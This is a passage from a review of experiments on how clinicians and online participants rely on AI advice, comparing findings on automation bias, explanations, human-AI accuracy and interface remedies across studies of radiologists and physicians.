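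An experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe suggests how much higher RAIR and RSR can be when people are better at the task. It used the same interface, participant pool and AI accuracy (73%) for several tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. On photographs of birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. If people's mistakes were independent of the AI's, and RAIR and RSR were equal, both rates were about 0.60 for the reviews and 0.86 for the birds.

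People from the same pool thus behaved like the lay group in the worked example on one task and did better than its experts on another. On this evidence, a physician's skill on the particular cases is a better guide to how well they will use advice than their profession is. A crowd worker on a task within ordinary knowledge may therefore be a closer model for an experienced clinician than a crowd worker who is guessing. The comparison is confounded, however, because people who doubt the AI's answer about a bird can check it against the markings in the photograph, while a hotel review offers very little to check.

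## Online findings retested on clinicians

Another way to test whether online findings transfer is to look for them in experiments where every participant is a clinician. These experiments have no lay group, so they cannot show how much doctors and crowd workers differ. But the doctors work on medical problems, usually from their own specialty, unlike the clinicians who sorted calls to a crisis hotline. The experiments therefore test the premise about people and the premise about mental work at the same time. If a finding reappears, it holds despite both changes, but if it disappears, either change could be the reason.

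Researchers have retested four online findings on clinicians often enough to allow a comparison. In the trials below, clinicians judged stored medical images, exam questions or *vignettes* (written patient cases that stand in for real patients). None of the trials was mainly about time limits.

### Following wrong advice

Lay people often accept an AI's mistakes. In the online experiment with 240 participants, they overrode the AI only about 40% of the time when it was wrong. When Xu and colleagues tested members of the public on photographs of moles, wrong advice lowered their accuracy by up to 21 percentage points.

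Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, looked for the same behaviour in 27 radiologists. Each graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Every image came with a grade supposedly suggested by an AI, though the review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that no real system was involved. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the AI, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

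Inexperienced radiologists graded 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the AI suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Moderately experienced radiologists graded 81.3% and 24.8% correctly. Even among very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

These falls of 37 to 60 points measure something different from the public's much smaller losses on the mole photographs. Xu and colleagues compared wrong advice with no advice, while Dratsch and colleagues compared wrong advice with right advice, so the Dratsch figures add the help from right suggestions to the harm from wrong ones.

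A rough calculation helps to separate the two. It assumes that right suggestions did not make the radiologists less accurate, and that the mammograms with wrong suggestions were about as hard as the rest. The inexperienced radiologists' accuracy without advice was then at most 79.7%, so when the advice was wrong they kept at least about a quarter (19.8 ÷ 79.7) of the answers they would have got right alone. The very experienced kept at least 55%. If both groups would have been right 60% of the time without advice, the inexperienced kept about a third and the very experienced about three-quarters. These shares are a rough equivalent of RSR, and on any of these assumptions wrong advice led even the very experienced to lose many right answers.

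*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* avoids this problem because its nine readers assessed the same 20 brain scans with and without AI. On some scans, the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in an artery. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. With only 30 readings at each level, this is weak evidence that great experience makes readers immune to the AI's errors, especially since the most experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment were not immune.

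Radiologists may find it harder to resist an AI's error when the AI misses disease than when it raises a false alarm, which at least gives them a particular spot to check. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an experiment in which radiologists' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI failed to flag the cancer. They also looked at these cases less often and for less time, so some may never have formed their own view for the AI to overturn.

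By contrast, when four doctors read prostate scans from 646 men with and without AI support, they rarely changed a correct judgement to match a wrong AI output, and more often corrected their own mistakes (Li, Mi and colleagues, 2026). The software made those errors itself, while Dratsch and colleagues planted theirs. Doctors may find planted errors more or less convincing than real ones, which limits every study that uses them, online or in a hospital.

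Physicians trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on large language models, which covered how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes for six vignettes and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations alongside their usual resources. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, and the others scored 84.9%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (interval 8.3 to 19.7).

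That average covers all six vignettes. If the planted errors had no effect on the three cases without them, the loss on the other three was about 28 points. Participants could also choose whether to consult ChatGPT, whereas most online studies show the advice automatically. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, which suggests an even larger loss among those who read the wrong advice. The trial again compared wrong advice with right advice. It also had no untrained group, so the course may have reduced over-reliance without eliminating it.

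The effect therefore runs in the same direction for clinicians as for online participants. Its size varies so much with experience that a single figure for crowd workers, or for doctors as a group, would mislead a hospital trying to predict how its own staff would respond.

### Explanations and over-reliance

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found that explaining an AI's answers made crowd workers more likely to accept them, whether they were right or wrong, and did not improve the joint accuracy of the workers and the AI. The workers judged the sentiment of reviews and answered questions from a law school admission test, and the AI was about as accurate as they were. Many designers of AI systems had hoped that explanations would help people notice when the AI was wrong.

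In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues gave each of 86 intensive care doctors 16 cases of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. For each patient, the doctor prescribed a rate of intravenous fluid and a dose of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. Depending on the case, the doctor saw no advice, what colleagues had prescribed, an AI's suggestion, or the AI's suggestion with a list of the patient data that had influenced it most.

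The AI's suggestion alone moved the fluid prescription by an average of 90 millilitres an hour from what doctors prescribed without advice, and the suggestion with an explanation moved it by 85. The average shift in the vasopressor dose was the same with and without the explanation. Doctors who rated the explanations useful followed the explained suggestions no more closely than those who rated them useless.

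The doctors differed from Bansal and colleagues' crowd workers, who became more compliant when they saw an explanation, possibly because doctors can judge whether an explanation makes medical sense. Several said the data listed in the explanation did not seem physiologically plausible, and such an explanation might put off as many doctors as it persuades. The experiment measured only how much the advice influenced doctors. The cases had no agreed right dose, so it could not show whether explanations helped doctors reject bad suggestions. Nagendran and colleagues cite an earlier study of a tool for choosing psychiatric drugs, which deliberately included poor recommendations and found that explanations did not protect clinicians from them.

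In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 patients, using a short description and at least one scan of each, and the researchers already knew the correct diagnoses. One group had no AI. The other three got advice from GPT-4, either as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

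The step-by-step format raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over no AI and by 7.2 points over the plain diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues attribute this mainly to radiologists spotting errors better when they could follow the reasoning, but their figures for wrong advice give little support to that explanation. When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning gave the same wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time. Those who saw the plain diagnosis did so 25.0% of the time when the brief accompanying text was accurate and 30.6% when it was not.

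Part of the gain came from better advice. When the researchers told GPT-4 to reason step by step, it got 16 of the 20 cases right instead of 15. That one case could account for up to about 4.5 of the 7.2 points, if radiologists' accuracy on it rose from zero to 90%. The step-by-step group remained ahead after adjusting for whether the AI's diagnosis and explanation were correct, so the reasoning probably had some effect of its own. It seems to have worked mostly by persuading radiologists to accept correct diagnoses, which does not protect against wrong ones.

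The list of five diagnoses did worst, even though doctors routinely draw up such lists themselves. When the top diagnosis was wrong, radiologists gave it as their own 63% to 80% of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list looks complete, so readers stop looking for diagnoses that aren't on it. The formats may differ less than these percentages imply, because the AI was wrong on different cases in each format and some radiologists would have made the same mistakes alone.

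Citations are another kind of explanation, and they seem more likely than most to prompt checking. For *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues built CORA, a system that answers questions about skin disease and shows passages from guidelines and textbooks as support. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw CORA's answer and its sources, rated whether each source supported the answer, and made a final choice.

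The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 mistakes and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. Their RAIR was 64.3% and their RSR was 64.6%, almost exactly the rates assumed for both groups in the earlier worked example. These physicians gained from the advice, unlike the experts in that example, because CORA was right about 87% of the time (calculated from the published counts).

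Behind these averages, results varied widely with whether physicians thought that any source supported CORA. When CORA was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians who thought that no source supported it kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%), compared with 8 of 23 (35%) for those who thought that at least one did. When CORA was right and the physician had been wrong, physicians corrected their mistake in 77% of cases when they saw support and in 34% when they did not.

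The split is too large to come from the small numbers alone, because the intervals for the two RSR figures, 79% to 100% and 17% to 53%, are far apart. Its cause is less certain, because Chanda and colleagues did not assign good and bad citations at random. The physicians rated the sources after seeing CORA's answer, and a physician who already doubted their own answer may have been readier both to find support in a passage and to switch. All participants saw citations, so the study also cannot show whether citations reduced or increased over-reliance overall. It does show that physicians can be misled even after reading and judging the evidence, which an instruction to "check the sources" would not prevent.

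These experiments support the weaker version of the online finding, that explanations do not reliably curb over-reliance. The stronger claim, that explanations increase acceptance of both right and wrong advice, did not hold for the intensive care doctors, and among the radiologists it depended on the format.

### Falling short of the AI alone

In the online hotel-review task, people using the AI did worse than the AI alone. The meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern on average in experiments where the AI outperformed people.

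In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) tested 180 radiologists hired at market rates through companies that read scans for hospitals. The radiologists estimated the probability of various diseases from chest X-rays. The researchers varied whether the radiologists also saw an AI's probability estimates and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI had not used.

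The AI was more accurate than almost two-thirds of the radiologists, but access to it did not improve their accuracy on average. Their estimates moved towards the AI's, and became more accurate when its predictions were confident and less accurate when they were uncertain. The clinical history did improve their diagnoses.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two errors in combining evidence. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight, which the researchers call *automation neglect*. The radiologists also treated the prediction as independent of what they had seen, although both came from the same image. Automation neglect alone would only waste some of the AI's benefit, but wrongly assuming independence can leave people worse off.

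Suppose that half of all patients have a disease. A radiologist notices a faint shadow and puts the probability at 70%, which is odds of 7 to 3. The AI also gives 70%, because of the same shadow. It has added nothing, so the radiologist should stay at 70%. Someone who treats the two as separate pieces of evidence multiplies the odds:

(7/3) × (7/3) ≈ 5.4, or a probability of 84%

If the radiologist also gives the AI only half the weight it deserves, the second factor becomes its square root:

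(7/3) × √(7/3) ≈ 3.6, or a probability of 78%

In this invented case, the radiologist gives the AI's advice too little weight but is still overconfident because of it. The case shows how people can lose accuracy by consulting an AI even when they underweight its advice. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these errors, it is usually best to give a case to either the radiologist or the AI, rather than to both together.

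Chen, Liu and colleagues (*Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?*, 2025) tested whether the crowd workers' pattern holds for experts. Eight radiologists each looked at 75 prostate scans, decided whether the patient had cancer that needed treatment, then saw the AI's answer and made a final decision. They were right 63.2% of the time alone and 66.2% with the AI, while the AI alone was right 69.3% of the time. The gap between the radiologists with the AI and the AI alone was not statistically significant over all 75 scans, but it was on the 50 that the researchers reused later.

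Chen and colleagues did not report RAIR or RSR, but both can be calculated from their counts. The radiologists initially disagreed with the AI in 181 decisions. The AI was right in 109 of these, and the radiologists switched to its answer in 29 of those. The radiologists were right in the other 72 and kept their answer in 64 of those. The next table compares the results with those for the physicians who used CORA.

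| | Prostate scans (Chen and colleagues) | Skin disease questions (Chanda and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Right alone | 63% | 71% |
| Right with AI | 66% | 83% |
| AI alone | 69% | 87% |
| RAIR | 27% | 64% |
| RSR | 89% | 65% |

Both groups of doctors did worse than the AI, but in different ways. The radiologists rarely abandoned a right answer, but they missed most chances to correct a wrong one. The physicians with CORA followed its right answers more often than the radiologists followed their AI's, but they also accepted more of its errors. The two groups differ more than one would expect if being a doctor determined how people treat advice. The radiologists had some reason to be wary, since their AI was wrong almost a third of the time, and they rated its accuracy at only 2.4 out of 5.

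Accuracy may also be an unfair standard for the radiologists. They kept 80 wrong answers against the AI's advice, and 63 of these were false alarms. But they also caught 16 cancers by insisting on cancer when the AI found none. A doctor who thinks a missed cancer is much worse than an unnecessary biopsy could reasonably accept about four false alarms for each cancer caught. Chen and colleagues mention this caution. Crowd workers judging hotel reviews have no comparable reason to prefer one kind of error, so the same shortfall in accuracy may reflect poor judgement by crowd workers but a deliberate choice by radiologists.

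After a break of at least 30 days, Chen and colleagues told the radiologists how accurate they and the AI had been, and began showing the AI's answer at the start of each case. On the 50 repeated scans, the radiologists' accuracy with the AI was 64.7%, compared with 65.7% before. They disagreed with the AI somewhat less often, but the researchers changed the feedback and the order together, so it is unclear which change was responsible.

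Language models have given similar results. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo et al., 2024), physicians in family, internal and emergency medicine who had access to a model did no better than those with conventional resources, and considerably worse than the model alone. So the pattern is common among clinicians, although its size depends on how much better the AI is than the doctors and how willing they are to change their minds.

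### Interface remedies

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested *cognitive forcing functions*, interface features that make people think before accepting advice. Crowd workers had to give their own answer first, wait for the AI's answer, or ask to see it. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation immediately, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

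*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the first of these designs, AI-after, with AI-before among 70 doctors, nearly all in internal medicine. The trial used a version of GPT-4 instructed to assess each vignette itself, then compare its assessment with the doctor's and criticise both. Twenty-seven doctors saw the AI's assessment first. The other 43 answered using conventional resources, then consulted the AI.

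Doctors scored 85% with AI-before and 82% with AI-after. The AI-after group had scored 75% before consulting the AI. The difference between AI-before and AI-after was not significant (interval from 1.7 points in favour of AI-after to 7.6 in favour of AI-before). But AI-before scored 8.9 points higher (interval 1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer that would affect a patient most directly.

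A designer might expect the reverse from the online result, but the two experiments do not contradict each other. Buçinca and colleagues measured over-reliance on wrong advice, whereas Everett and colleagues planted no errors, and their AI alone scored 87%. With advice that good, a sequence that makes doctors more willing to accept it will tend to raise their scores, even if it would also make them more vulnerable to the AI's errors. Designs A and B in the earlier worked example involve the same trade-off.

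The trial also revealed a problem that online experiments usually rule out by fixing the advice in advance. In AI-after, the doctors typed in their own assessment before the AI gave its own. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's supposedly independent list in 48% of AI-after cases, but in only 3% of AI-before cases. The AI had apparently anchored on the doctor's answer. A doctor who answers before a chatbot does may therefore mistake a partial repetition of their own answer for a second opinion. A designer could prevent this by having the AI generate its answer before it receives the doctor's.

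Everett and colleagues used the same vignettes and scoring as Goh and colleagues, whose doctors got no significant benefit from an unmodified GPT-4. Everett and colleagues credit the improvement in their trial to their design. This is plausible because the AI's own score was similar in both trials, but no one randomly assigned doctors to one trial or the other. The doctors in the later trial may have been more used to chatbots, as 27 of the 70 used generative AI at least weekly.

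Another kind of remedy is to tell people when to be careful. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 AI-trained physicians six vignettes with optional recommendations from ChatGPT. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a red, amber or green light rating each recommendation, which the researchers calculated from the assessments of three different language models. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (1.4 to 13.9).

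In the earlier Pakistani trial, planted errors had lowered physicians' scores by 14 points, so a gain of this size could offset about half of that loss, if the two trials are comparable. But the traffic light differs from cognitive forcing because it adds information from three other models, and a physician could improve simply by following it. A waiting period adds no information about the patient, so any benefit has to come from the person's own thinking. The score also combines cases with right and wrong advice, so it does not show how far the cues reduced over-reliance. If the three models made the same mistake as ChatGPT, a green light would presumably make over-reliance worse.

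### Advice adaptation

Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, tested whether less prescriptive advice protects doctors from a poor AI. They gave 228 American critical care physicians four to six vignettes each of complicated sepsis. For each one, the physician chose a treatment for the next four hours from 14 to 16 options, most of them arranged on a grid of fluid plans against vasopressor plans. Five sepsis experts had rated every option beforehand without seeing the AI's advice, and the options with the top rating counted as optimal.

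The researchers randomly assigned each physician to one of three formats for the AI's advice: a single recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. Each physician also decided one case without advice. The AI had done well on sepsis patients overall, but the researchers deliberately chose the kind of case it did badly on.

| Advice | Physicians' choices that were optimal | If they had always followed the advice |
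|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| Recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation made far better choices than the recommended ones, and significantly better choices than physicians who saw options to avoid. They also did better than physicians without advice, but that difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). The result surprised the researchers, who had expected the less prescriptive formats to leave more room for independent thought. It contrasts with the hotline experiment, in which flags protected people from a biased AI better than orders did.

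Physicians who received advice chose the recommended plan more often than physicians without advice did (26.8% against 8.0%). The increase was not significantly smaller when the recommendation was poor, so ignoring bad recommendations does not explain why they did well. The response that helped them was *advice adaptation*, Sivaraman and colleagues' term for taking part of the recommendation and changing the rest, which produced a plan next to the AI's on the grid. For example, if the AI recommended more than a litre of fluid and no vasopressor, a physician might agree about the fluid but add a vasopressor.

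Physicians made these adjustments selectively. The share who chose a plan next to the recommendation rose from 25.5% to 38.8% when the recommendation was poor and fell from 48.7% to 21.3% when it was good. The increase was not significant by itself. Among physicians given a poor recommendation, those who chose a plan next to it were much more likely to reach an optimal treatment than those who chose one further away. Several physicians wrote that the AI had made them think harder about the patient, and one explained, "I felt like someone else was watching over me judging my decision."

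A task with two options cannot show this behaviour, because someone who has to call a review genuine or deceptive can only accept or reject the AI's answer. RAIR and RSR rest on the same division, since they measure whether a person ended up with the right answer after a disagreement. If a researcher recorded only whether physicians followed the AI, the one who accepted the fluid and added a vasopressor would count as having rejected the advice, although it had shaped the decision. Online tasks with numerical estimates come closer, because the weight of advice records partial movement towards the AI's estimate. But a person in these tasks can only raise or lower a number, and cannot keep one part of a recommendation while replacing another.

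This is a reason to doubt that online rankings of interfaces apply to treatment decisions. In a two-option task, the best protection against a poor AI is to weaken its influence. When a decision has several parts, a clear but imperfect proposal may be more useful than a vague one, because a skilled person can correct it. Telling the sepsis physicians which options to avoid gave them little to correct and sometimes steered them away from good treatments. When the AI wrongly advised against a plan, the share who chose it fell from 15.5% to 4.1%.

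The evidence for advice adaptation is still limited because it comes from a secondary analysis of six vignettes. Different cases could have given a different result, since a poor recommendation is easier to repair when it is one step from an optimal plan than when it is on the opposite side of the grid. The physicians took a median of 106 seconds per decision, and repairing a plan presumably takes more thought than accepting or rejecting it.

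### The four findings compared

| Finding | Online result | Clinician result | Direction | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People follow wrong advice | Lay people overrode a wrong AI in about 40% of cases | Dratsch and colleagues: 20% to 46% correct with wrong suggestions, 80% to 82% with right ones | Holds | Does not carry over; depends heavily on experience |
| Explanations do not reliably curb over-reliance | Bansal and colleagues: more acceptance of right and wrong answers alike | Spitzer and colleagues: step-by-step reasoning left acceptance of wrong diagnoses about the same, and lists appeared to raise it | Holds in its cautious form | Unknown; varies with the format |
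| Person plus AI falls short of the AI alone | Hotel reviews: 69% against 73% | Chen and colleagues: 66% against 69%; Chanda and colleagues: 83% against 87% | Mostly holds | Similar gaps, but from very different RAIR and RSR |
| Interface remedies work | Buçinca and colleagues: cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance | Qazi and colleagues: cues added 7.6 points; Everett and colleagues: no overall difference between AI-before and AI-after | Some remedies help, but online rankings are unreliable | Unknown; the trials used different remedies and measures |

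## How invented tasks differ from clinical cases

Rankings of interfaces from online studies held up poorly among clinicians, possibly because the task changed along with the people. A maze or an imaginary disease may not require the same thinking as a patient. Invented tasks and clinical cases also differ in what people know beforehand, how easily they can check advice, how often the AI is wrong and whether anyone tells them the right answer. Some of these differences should make online participants rely on AI more than clinicians do, and others less.

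### Why researchers invent tasks

An invented task gives every participant the same starting knowledge. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, asked 169 psychology students to diagnose "Lindsay Syndrome", which does not exist. Each tissue sample was a square of dark and light cells, and students learned a simple rule for classifying it, for example, that a sample with more dark cells than light ones was positive. Half of the students also saw labels from a fictitious AI. The AI was right on 50 of the 60 samples and wrong on all ten samples with 40% dark and 60% light cells.

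Students with the AI misclassified an average of 2.2 of those ten samples, compared with 0.7 for students without it. People who had used the AI kept making its mistakes when they later worked without it. Lindsay Syndrome is an invented disease, so students had no existing opinions about it. With a real disease, some might have spotted the errors from something they had read, or might already have shared the AI's bias.

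Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, chose mazes because they could set the difficulty. A simulated AI recommended one of four exits. Six crowd workers tried the mazes beforehand, and the researchers discarded easy mazes that anyone failed and harder ones that everyone solved. They fixed the AI's accuracy at 80%, close to the 83.5% that people had achieved alone in pilot studies, so neither was much more accurate overall. Having four exits also makes over-reliance easier to measure, because people who guess will agree with wrong advice only a quarter of the time, compared with half the time in a two-option task.

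### What clinicians know that the AI does not

Making a task equally unfamiliar to every participant controls for prior knowledge, but it also means that no one can reject advice because of something they know from outside the task, which is one of the best reasons to reject it. In the maze and alien prescription puzzles, everything a participant needs is on the screen, whereas an emergency physician can get more information by questioning the patient.

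*Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) tested whether such extra information matters, using the records of 3,617 patients who came to emergency departments with bleeding in the gut. A standard risk score for these patients combines nine facts, such as blood pressure and haemoglobin, but leaves out whether the patient takes blood thinners. The researchers formed 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values on all nine. In 44 pairs, physicians had admitted one patient and sent the other home, and only one of the two later needed urgent treatment, returned to hospital or died. Physicians had admitted that patient in 42 of the 44 pairs.

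Some of that success may be circular, because admission makes urgent treatment more likely. Despite their extra knowledge, physicians were also less accurate overall than a rule of admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been. They made the right admission decision for 55% of patients, compared with 60% for the rule, and caught 99% of the patients who needed care, compared with 98%. Having information that an AI lacks should help clinicians reject its wrong advice, which would raise their RSR, but it also gives them more grounds for rejecting advice that is right.

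Having a firm opinion may protect people from being swayed by AI advice less than having extra facts does. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026), 377 people in the United States looked at photographs of faces and estimated how likely each person was to be over 21. They were then given an AI's answer, either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could revise their estimate. Participants changed their estimates most when the AI contradicted a near-certain view, whereas standard models of belief predict that people who are nearly certain will change least. Even so, those participants ended up further from the AI's answer than people who had been undecided.

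However, the participants and the AI saw the same photograph, so a confident participant had no evidence that the AI lacked. A radiologist who sees only the scan is in much the same position. But a physician may be confident because of something the patient said, and online studies probably overstate how readily such a physician would give up a right answer.

A medical theme does not by itself make an invented task resemble a clinical case. Turchi, Mikhaylova and colleagues (2025), in *Ecological Validity Missing in AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Research*, asked ten dental specialists to diagnose mouth lesions from photographs with an AI's help. One senior clinician told the researchers, "We don't actually work this way", and mentioned braces, smoking and age. The specialists were trained for the task, but the researchers had removed much of the information that specialists would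 normally use.

### How easily people can check the advice

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only when they help people verify the AI's answer. Fok and Weld list 29 tests of explanations from earlier studies. In five, they judged that the explanation let people check the answer, for example by quoting a passage containing the answer to a factual question. In all five, people with the AI's help did better than either people or the AI alone, which is called complementarity. In the other 24, people either did not achieve complementarity or also achieved it without explanations.

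The pattern is clear-cut partly because Fok and Weld could see the results when they classified the explanations. The maze experiments are better evidence because Vasconcelos and colleagues deliberately varied how much effort it took to check the AI's advice. In the largest mazes, participants followed wrong advice less often when a line showed the AI's route than when they saw only its chosen exit. In the smaller mazes, which people could easily solve themselves, the line made no clear difference. Written directions ("left, left, up") took more effort to follow than the line and led to more over-reliance. In one group of 15 people, the line turned blue wherever the AI's route had gone through a wall, and nobody followed the wrong advice.

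Few medical explanations are as easy to check as the maze AI's routes. Whenever that AI was wrong, its route crossed a wall, so anyone who traced the route would find the flaw. A heat map on a photograph of a mole shows which area influenced the AI, but the diagnosis can be wrong even when the map highlights the right area. A correct diagnosis may also come with a faulty explanation, so a doctor who spots the fault may reject good advice.

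The effect of this difference depends on the clinical task. Clinicians cannot quickly check a prediction that a patient will die within a month, so a study with highlighted mazes would probably understate how often they follow wrong predictions. Radiologists can look again at a spot that the AI has marked, so a study with hotel reviews, which are hard to check, may overstate their over-reliance. The effort of checking is therefore a better guide to which online study to learn from than whether the task has a medical theme.

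### Predicting the AI instead of deciding

Some studies move further from real decisions by using a *proxy task*, in which participants predict the AI's output instead of making a decision with its help. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared a proxy task with the decision it stood for. Workers on Mechanical Turk saw photographs of meals. In the proxy task, they knew how much fat each meal contained and predicted whether the AI would put it above a given level. In the decision task, they judged the fat content themselves, with the AI's advice. The AI's explanations were either four similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

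In the proxy task, 62% of participants preferred the AI that showed similar meals, but in the decision task, 63% preferred the one that listed ingredients. Yet when the AI's advice was wrong, participants in the decision task made the right decision 63% of the time with similar meals and only 48% of the time with ingredients. This difference did not appear in the proxy task, where participants did about equally badly with both explanations when the AI was wrong (40% and 41%).

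Buçinca, Lin and colleagues suggest that people must study an AI's explanations to predict its output, but can ignore them when making a decision of their own. If so, proxy tasks make users look more attentive than they will be at work. Participants in both tasks were crowd workers who saw the same kind of photographs, so the experiment did not directly test clinicians. But if changing only the question can reverse people's preferences and hide a 15-point difference between designs, there is little reason to expect a ranking of designs to hold when the people, subject and setting change too.

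### How often the AI is wrong

Researchers plant many errors so that they have enough to study. The AI was wrong on 20% of the mazes, 25% of the meals and 17% of the tissue samples. A participant in the maze study saw six wrong answers in about 20 minutes.

Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists in a hospital system that had introduced an AI to detect blood clots in the lungs. When the AI found no clot, the radiologists disagreed 3% of the time. They each read about ten of these scans a month, so a typical radiologist would dispute a negative result about once every three months at most. Disagreements are only a rough guide to errors, because the radiologist may be wrong, and a clot that both miss counts as agreement. Even so, a few disputes a year is far less often than six errors in 20 minutes.

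People get worse at noticing a signal as it becomes rarer and as they watch for longer. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), which borrows this finding to study language models, describes it as well documented in humans. Signal detection theory, the usual framework for such tasks, separates *sensitivity*, how well a person tells a signal from the background, from *criterion*, how much evidence they need before they report one. Lapses of attention reduce sensitivity, but rarity can also raise the criterion of someone who is paying full attention.

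Suppose a radiologist notices something odd that is five times as likely to appear when the AI is wrong as when it is right. If the AI is wrong in 20% of cases, the odds that it is wrong in this one rise from 1:4 to 5:4, a probability of 56%. If it is wrong in 1% of cases, the odds rise from 1:99 to 5:99, a probability of only about 5%. The same observation justifies overriding the first AI but not the second, unless missing an error does far more harm than raising a false alarm.

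Frequent planted errors in the AI's advice should make online participants more suspicious than users of a reliable clinical tool. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023) reports little over-reliance in a fault-detection task and suggests that the AI's low reliability may be the reason. A reliable tool can still do less total harm, even if people follow a larger share of its errors. In 1,000 cases, people who follow half the errors of an AI that is wrong 20% of the time make 100 mistakes because of it, while people who follow 90% of the errors of an AI that is wrong 1% of the time make nine.

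Reliance also changes over periods longer than any online session. The radiologists in the hospital system rejected 30% of the clots that the AI reported in the first year, but only 12% in the second. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues note that the radiologists may have learned that the AI was usually right, or simply begun to defer to it.

The pace of online studies may increase over-reliance, the opposite of the effect of their frequent errors. Turchi and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that a long, uninterrupted run of cases encourages complacency, and the dental specialists in their study expected to consult an AI mainly on difficult cases. Over-reliance would therefore be higher in online studies than among clinicians who use an AI occasionally. This matters less for radiologists who work through a queue in which the AI has assessed every scan.

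One way to study rare errors in the workplace is a *reliance drill*, which *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) describes as deliberately making a real system's advice worse to see whether its users notice. A hospital could do this without endangering patients by mixing old scans with known diagnoses into the ordinary queue.

### Whether people learn the right answer

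In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the 74 papers in the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. The typical study had one session and no practice, and the median number of cases was 30. Only ten of the 74 papers had at least one condition in which participants were told the right answer after each case.

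In studies without this feedback, people with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.17 (Hedges' g, as before). In studies with feedback, they did better by 0.12. The estimated difference between the two groups of studies was 0.34, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.69. The difference was larger among studies that also gave explanations, at 0.60 (0 to 0.94), which would make sense if feedback teaches people which explanations to believe.

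The evidence for this is tentative, as Berger and colleagues acknowledge. None of the studies randomly assigned participants to get feedback or not, and only 24 of the 370 results came from conditions with both feedback and explanations. Researchers may also give feedback more often in tasks that suit people better.

Clinicians, like participants in the usual online study, often get little feedback. Of 35,896 patients whose first lung scan the AI had assessed, only 3.8% had another within 30 days that might have shown whether the AI or the clinician was right. An emergency physician may never hear what happened to a patient who went home. A study that reveals the answer after every case therefore probably overstates how quickly clinicians would learn when to trust an AI. But clinicians use a tool for years, so even sparse feedback may eventually teach them something that participants can't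 learn from 30 cases with no feedback.

### When even an ideal reasoner would be stuck

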